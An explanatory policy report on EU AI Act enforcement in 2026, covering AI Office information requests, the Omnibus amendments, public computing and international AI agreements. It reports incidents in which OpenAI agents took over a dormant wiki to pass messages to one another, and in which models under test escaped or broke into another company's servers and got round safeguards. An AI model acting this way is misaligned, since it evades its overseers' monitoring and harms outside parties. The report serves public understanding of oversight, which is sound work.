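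The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Borak reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September without naming the companies. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*.

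By then another incident was becoming public. Researchers had found that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. Over two months the agents wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning that the models had acted in ways it did not intend. Two days later Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when.

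The date matters because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before speaking publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

It is also doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Hennis, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), argues that the wiki does not clearly meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account points to a breach of fundamental rights law. A company in doubt still has some reason to file, because under the Code of Practice a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis also points out that the Code, unlike the Act, covers near misses. If near misses suggest that a company's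 risks are no longer acceptable, the company must reassess its safety framework, even if it does not have to file a report with the Office.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models worldwide. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she said the subjects of the requests included security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she named no companies.

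On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies the Commission was investigating. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has since confirmed the requests to both companies, but has not publicly confirmed that the Office found the earlier documents insufficient. Some reports date these requests to October, but Virkkunen's description also fits the August round, so the two sets of requests may overlap.

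In November a Commission spokesperson told the news site Rapporteur that the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg on the record that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). As of 6 December the Commission had not announced any proceedings, and opening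 them would not mean it had found a breach.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

Lawyers questioned in October whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. They rely on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* makes clear that this exclusion covers work on commercial products as well as pure science. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Both companies' breaches happened during tests. The lawyers argue that if the models were not yet on the market, the companies had no Article 55 duties to violate.

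The case for the Commission begins with Article 55(1)(b), which covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the article did not cover anything that happened before release. Under Recital 114, providers should also evaluate a model before it first reaches the market and manage its risks throughout its lifecycle. In the Commission's guidelines, that lifecycle begins with the main training run.

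The lawyers answer that Article 55 binds the provider of a model, and that under the Act a company becomes a provider by placing the model on the market. They conclude that a company must deal with the development risks of the models it sells, but has no duties under Article 55 for a model it never sells.

OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it had never released. The exclusion is hard to avoid in this case, and the possible ways around it have their own problems.

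Under the guidelines, some internal use counts as placing a model on the market. A model that engineers use to write the code for ChatGPT might qualify, but one they are only testing probably would not. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal use and examines several arguments that it does. For example, the Act might apply because a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, or because people in the EU use the system's output. But the Act defines putting into service as requiring use in the EU, so the first argument is difficult to apply to a laboratory in California.

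Recital 25 also limits the research exemption. An AI system that researchers merely use as a tool stays within the Act unless it was developed solely for scientific research. This could help the Commission if a company's agents were doing its ordinary research work when they escaped, but less so if the agents were themselves being tested.

The Commission could also point out that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions, since an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which suggests a deliberate trial rather than an escape.

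The Commission's best option is probably to look at the models that OpenAI sells. Article 55 applies to those with systemic risk, and OpenAI must keep a safety framework for them because it signed the Code. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would be more convincing if the Commission could show that the same weakness, such as poor monitoring, also affected models on the market. Answers to the November questions about changes in risk assessment and security would help show this.

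The exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so later tests of that model fall under the Act. If Anthropic was testing a version of Claude that customers could already use, it had to manage that version's systemic risks during the tests too.

New versions are harder to classify. Under the guidelines, further training by the same provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, while a new large training run starts a new model. An updated version could therefore count as already on the market even if no customer had used it yet, but a wholly new model would not. If a company released the new model some months after an escape, Article 55 would then apply to it, and the company's risk assessment should take the escape into account. It is much less certain whether the Commission could fine the company for the escape itself.

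The companies could also argue that a fine would be retroactive, because the breaches happened before Article 101 began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the duties for new models had already applied for a year by then, and a failure to manage risks would be easier to punish if it continued after 2 August than if it ended in July.

The Act's wording supports the lawyers more strongly if a model never reaches the market, and the Commission if it is already on sale. The exclusion suits products that can harm outsiders only after release, but agents can now cause such harm during a test. Recital 25 states that other EU law still applies to research, so a company outside the AI Act may still be held responsible for a break-in. Only the EU's Court of Justice can issue a binding ruling on the dispute.

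### Whether the Office has the capacity

Christoph writes that the unit overseeing the most advanced models is small, and that even fewer outsiders are qualified to test them. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit in 2026.

Virkkunen replies that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and a separate Commission unit support them. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the annual budget. It also lets the Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules for AI systems under its supervision.

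Outside experts could fill some of the gap. The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or choose from a standing list. When judging whether experts are independent, it must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the most experienced people, since organisations that test advanced models often work for the developers.

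The criticism of the Office's pace is weaker. Christoph compares that pace with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, that December. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, it will have taken about as long. The later stages can also be slow, as the Commission did not fine X until December 2025, two years after opening proceedings.

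The Office also relies on what companies report about themselves, which is a more serious weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer breaches, but outside researchers found the activity on the wiki, which no existing monitoring had caught. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission can already fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, but it has to detect them first.

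Testing a model would not fully solve this problem, because an evaluation under Article 92 can show what the model can do now but not how well a company supervised it in July. The Office needs internal records and accounts from people who were there to establish that. According to McNeil, the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff, and the Whistleblower Tool lets employees contact the Office without going through their employer.

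## The 2026 amendments, public computing and diplomacy

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply that month too, but the Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started.

### Late standards and missing authorities

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, but it doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or a list of tests. Harmonised standards should supply those details. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

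In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

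The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers a provider's quality-management system in any sector. Quality management is only one of a provider's duties. The Commission published the reference to the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. That was ten weeks after the original start date.

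Many governments were late too. Each member state had to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves outside assessors, by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). On 17 June the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had named both authorities. Twelve, including France, Germany and Spain, had named one or had only a draft law or an announcement. Six, including Austria and Belgium, had named neither.

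The delay also suited a broader political programme. The Council's announcement, reproduced in the European External Action Service's *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the law to two 2024 reports on Europe's economy by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. EU leaders responded that November by calling for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten packages to loosen EU rules on subjects from farming to chemicals. The AI amendments are part of the seventh.

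### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council settled their positions in March 2026. The table is based on Cuatrecasas, which compares what each of them wanted with the result.

| Issue | Commission | Parliament | Council | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Once the Commission decides that standards are ready | Fixed dates | Fixed dates | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
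| AI-generated sexual imagery | No new ban | Ban on non-consensual intimate images | Ban on "nudifier" apps and child sexual abuse material | Ban on both |
| Use of sensitive data to detect bias | If necessary | If strictly necessary | If strictly necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deadline for existing generators to mark their output | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
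| Product-safety laws in Annex I | No transfer | Leave AI in all these products to sector law | Leave AI in machinery to sector law | Leave AI in machinery to sector law |

Under the Commission's plan, the duties for Annex III uses would have started six months after it declared the standards ready, and those for Annex I products after twelve. The plan also set latest start dates in case the standards were not declared ready, and Parliament and the Council made those the fixed dates in law. Companies now know when the duties will start, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

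Fixed dates also remove an incentive to delay. Companies that will have to follow the standards help to write them, and under the Commission's plan they could have gained time by working slowly.

Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The negotiators hoped to finish in late April, but Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that they could not agree on Annex I. The AI Act's duties apply directly to most products in that annex, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Parliament wanted the laws on each type of product to set the AI requirements instead.

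The deal of 7 May did this only for machinery. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028. For the other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the AI Act's duties it can limit because sector law already protects people equally well.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software that sends lifts to the busiest floors to shorten waiting times would normally fall outside the definition, but software that stops a lift when its doors are blocked would still count, because people could be hurt if it failed.

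Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Support was much weaker than in March. The two members who had steered the text through Parliament described it differently in Parliament's announcement. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the law extended some deadlines while preserving the Act's architecture. The Council approved the text on 29 June.

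### The ban on sexual imagery

The best-known addition is a ban that followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, which had altered photographs of real women and girls to undress them. Both Parliament and the Council included a ban in their March positions, before the trilogues, and Cuatrecasas found that the Council did so first. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, instead credits Parliament with introducing it during the trilogues.

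A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system whose purpose is to make such images, or a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Examples of safeguards in the law's recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. If users find a way round the safeguards, the provider must respond.

For adults, the ban covers only realistic images of an identifiable person that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity, and only if that person has not explicitly consented. It therefore does not cover a fake photograph of a colleague in a bikini, although many of the Grok images were of that kind.

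Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the banned material. The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people who use AI privately, so a teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate does not breach the Act, and the case is left to criminal law.

### Bias data, smaller firms, literacy and sandboxes

Under the original Act, only providers of high-risk systems could use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias. Deployers and the providers of other systems and models now can too. A city that uses software to score permit applications could use such data to check whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority. The provision does not require these checks, and anyone who runs one must meet the same strict conditions as the provider of a high-risk system.

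Some relief for small companies now extends to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as firms above the small-business limits that have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They can file simpler technical documentation and get priority in regulatory sandboxes. Their maximum fine is the lower of the two statutory figures instead of the higher. For most breaches, this cuts the maximum fine for a firm with a turnover of €100 million from €15 million to €3 million.

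The Commission wanted to drop companies' AI literacy duty and have governments encourage training instead, but Parliament kept the duty in a weaker form. The law firm Lewis Silkin expects companies to document their training but not to certify what each employee knows. The Commission also proposed ending registration for Annex III systems that providers judge exempt from the high-risk rules. The final law keeps the registration but requires less information, so outsiders can still find out which companies have exempted their systems.

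National governments have an extra year, until August 2027, to offer a sandbox. The Council had asked for December 2027. The AI Office may also open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises.

### Whether the delay was justified

The case for delay is that companies could not know what compliance required. A provider may legally comply without a harmonised standard, but it then has to choose its own tests and hope that the authority accepts them. In a country without an authority, it cannot ask whether its tests are acceptable. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work this out, while a small one may have to repeat the work when the standard is published.

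Civil society groups objected that the delay would harm the people the Act is meant to protect. The duties for hiring, credit and exam-scoring tools start 16 months late, and those for AI in products start a year late. The EU's data protection authorities shared some of this concern in a joint opinion of January 2026. They also asked lawmakers to keep the registration duty and the "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data, and lawmakers kept both.

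Critics also complain that the delay rewards those who prepared late. Governments and standards bodies missed their deadlines, and companies that had waited got more time after others had already paid to prepare. The exemption for systems already on the market also gives a firm a reason to launch a hiring tool before December 2027 instead of using the time to prepare for the high-risk duties.

The argument about standards is a convincing reason to delay the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where engineers need agreed measurements, but a much weaker reason to delay an employer's duties to tell applicants that it uses AI, keep logs for six months and put a competent person in charge. Lawmakers could have started those duties in 2026 and postponed the technical ones, although employers would then have had to oversee tools whose makers did not yet have to give them proper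 instructions.

People harmed in the meantime also lack a remedy that the Commission once planned. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have helped claimants who cannot see inside the software. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

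A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination, so an applicant rejected by a biased tool would receive nothing under it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, accused the Commission of neglecting AI liability, and that other members have proposed adding liability rules to the Act.

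### Supercomputers, AI factories and gigafactories

The EU also wants Europe to have more computing power of its own. It pursues this mainly through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership founded in 2018 through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers together. The largest, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025 and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU and Germany share its cost of about €500 million, which includes several years of operation.

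An AI factory combines a supercomputer with data, training and technical help for start-ups and researchers. It is often an existing computing centre with new equipment and staff. EuroHPC chose 19 in three rounds between December 2024 and October 2025, backed by about €2.5 billion of EU and national money. That money is committed, but much of it is for machines that the centres had yet to order and install when they were chosen.

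InvestAI is nominally much larger. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced it in February 2025 as a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. Private companies and investors had said they might put about €150 billion of this into European AI over five years. The other €50 billion was to be public money, partly from existing EU programmes, and included €20 billion for gigafactories.

A gigafactory would have around 100,000 advanced chips, enough to train very large models. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites. Under rules adopted in January 2026, the EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host countries must at least match its share. Private investors would have to provide most of the rest.

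In November 2026 von der Leyen spoke of seven gigafactories costing about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). The gigafactories were still plans, and the €30 billion was an estimate of their cost.

Each of JUPITER's chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that when training a language model. At that rate, JUPITER would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. That much computation would take JUPITER about 20 months, and a gigafactory with the same type of chip less than five. These rough estimates assume that the machines do no other work, but JUPITER also has to serve climate scientists, physicists and many others.

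Supporters of public computing argue that Europe depends too heavily on American companies for computing power that its hospitals, factories and governments will need every day. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on exports of AI chips that would have applied to Poland and most other EU countries. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May, but it had shown that Washington could restrict an ally's access to the chips.

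The main concern is that the new centres will run on American chips. If the United States stopped exports, a gigafactory could keep using the chips it had but could not replace or add to them. Public computing therefore protects Europe better against losing access to American cloud services than against losing its supply of chips.

Europe also has few companies that train models large enough to fill a gigafactory. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, wants to concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics, where European companies could become customers. His blueprint proposes raising Europe's share of global computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

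### International agreements and American opposition

The AI Act applies to foreign companies only when they do business in the EU, so the Commission has also sought international rules, most of which are voluntary.

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, published the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies promise to test their models, report incidents and invest in security, but the code isn't binding on them or on governments. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish reports on how they follow the code, but they write these reports themselves.

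**The Council of Europe** is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its AI convention, a treaty open for signature since September 2024, binds only the countries that ratify it. They must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country can choose how to address the risks from other companies' use of AI. The EU and the United States both signed in 2024, and the EU intends to meet its obligations mainly through the AI Act.

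The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises research in an annual report and cannot give orders.

American officials have also opposed the EU's own law. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned European governments that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. That April the US mission to the EU pressed the Commission to drop the Code of Practice, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. This pressure doesn't change those companies' obligations under the AI Act, but it makes enforcement riskier for the Commission, because a large fine could set off a trade dispute affecting European carmakers or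 farmers.

The incidents of summer 2026 gave the Commission a new argument for international rules. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led an appeal to bring the most advanced models under control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points to AI systems that had got round the safeguards in their tests. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission wanted mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Four days after publication, 26 countries supported the appeal, but the United States and China did not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The appeal is a political statement, so its supporters have no legal duty to introduce the tests.

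On 9 November a smaller group signed a declaration in Paris. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the signatories were six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration is not binding and has no deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have stricter duties under the AI Act.

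The Commission hoped for more after the American midterm elections that month, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Uuk's summary of Financial Times reporting, von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expected this to take time. Virkkunen was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 group of large economies and the UN. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which several civil society groups want the EU to support.

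The new Congress could pass an American law on model testing if it overrode a presidential veto. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, though, and two-thirds of the Senate must then approve it. Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax", so a binding agreement that includes the United States is unlikely while he is in office.
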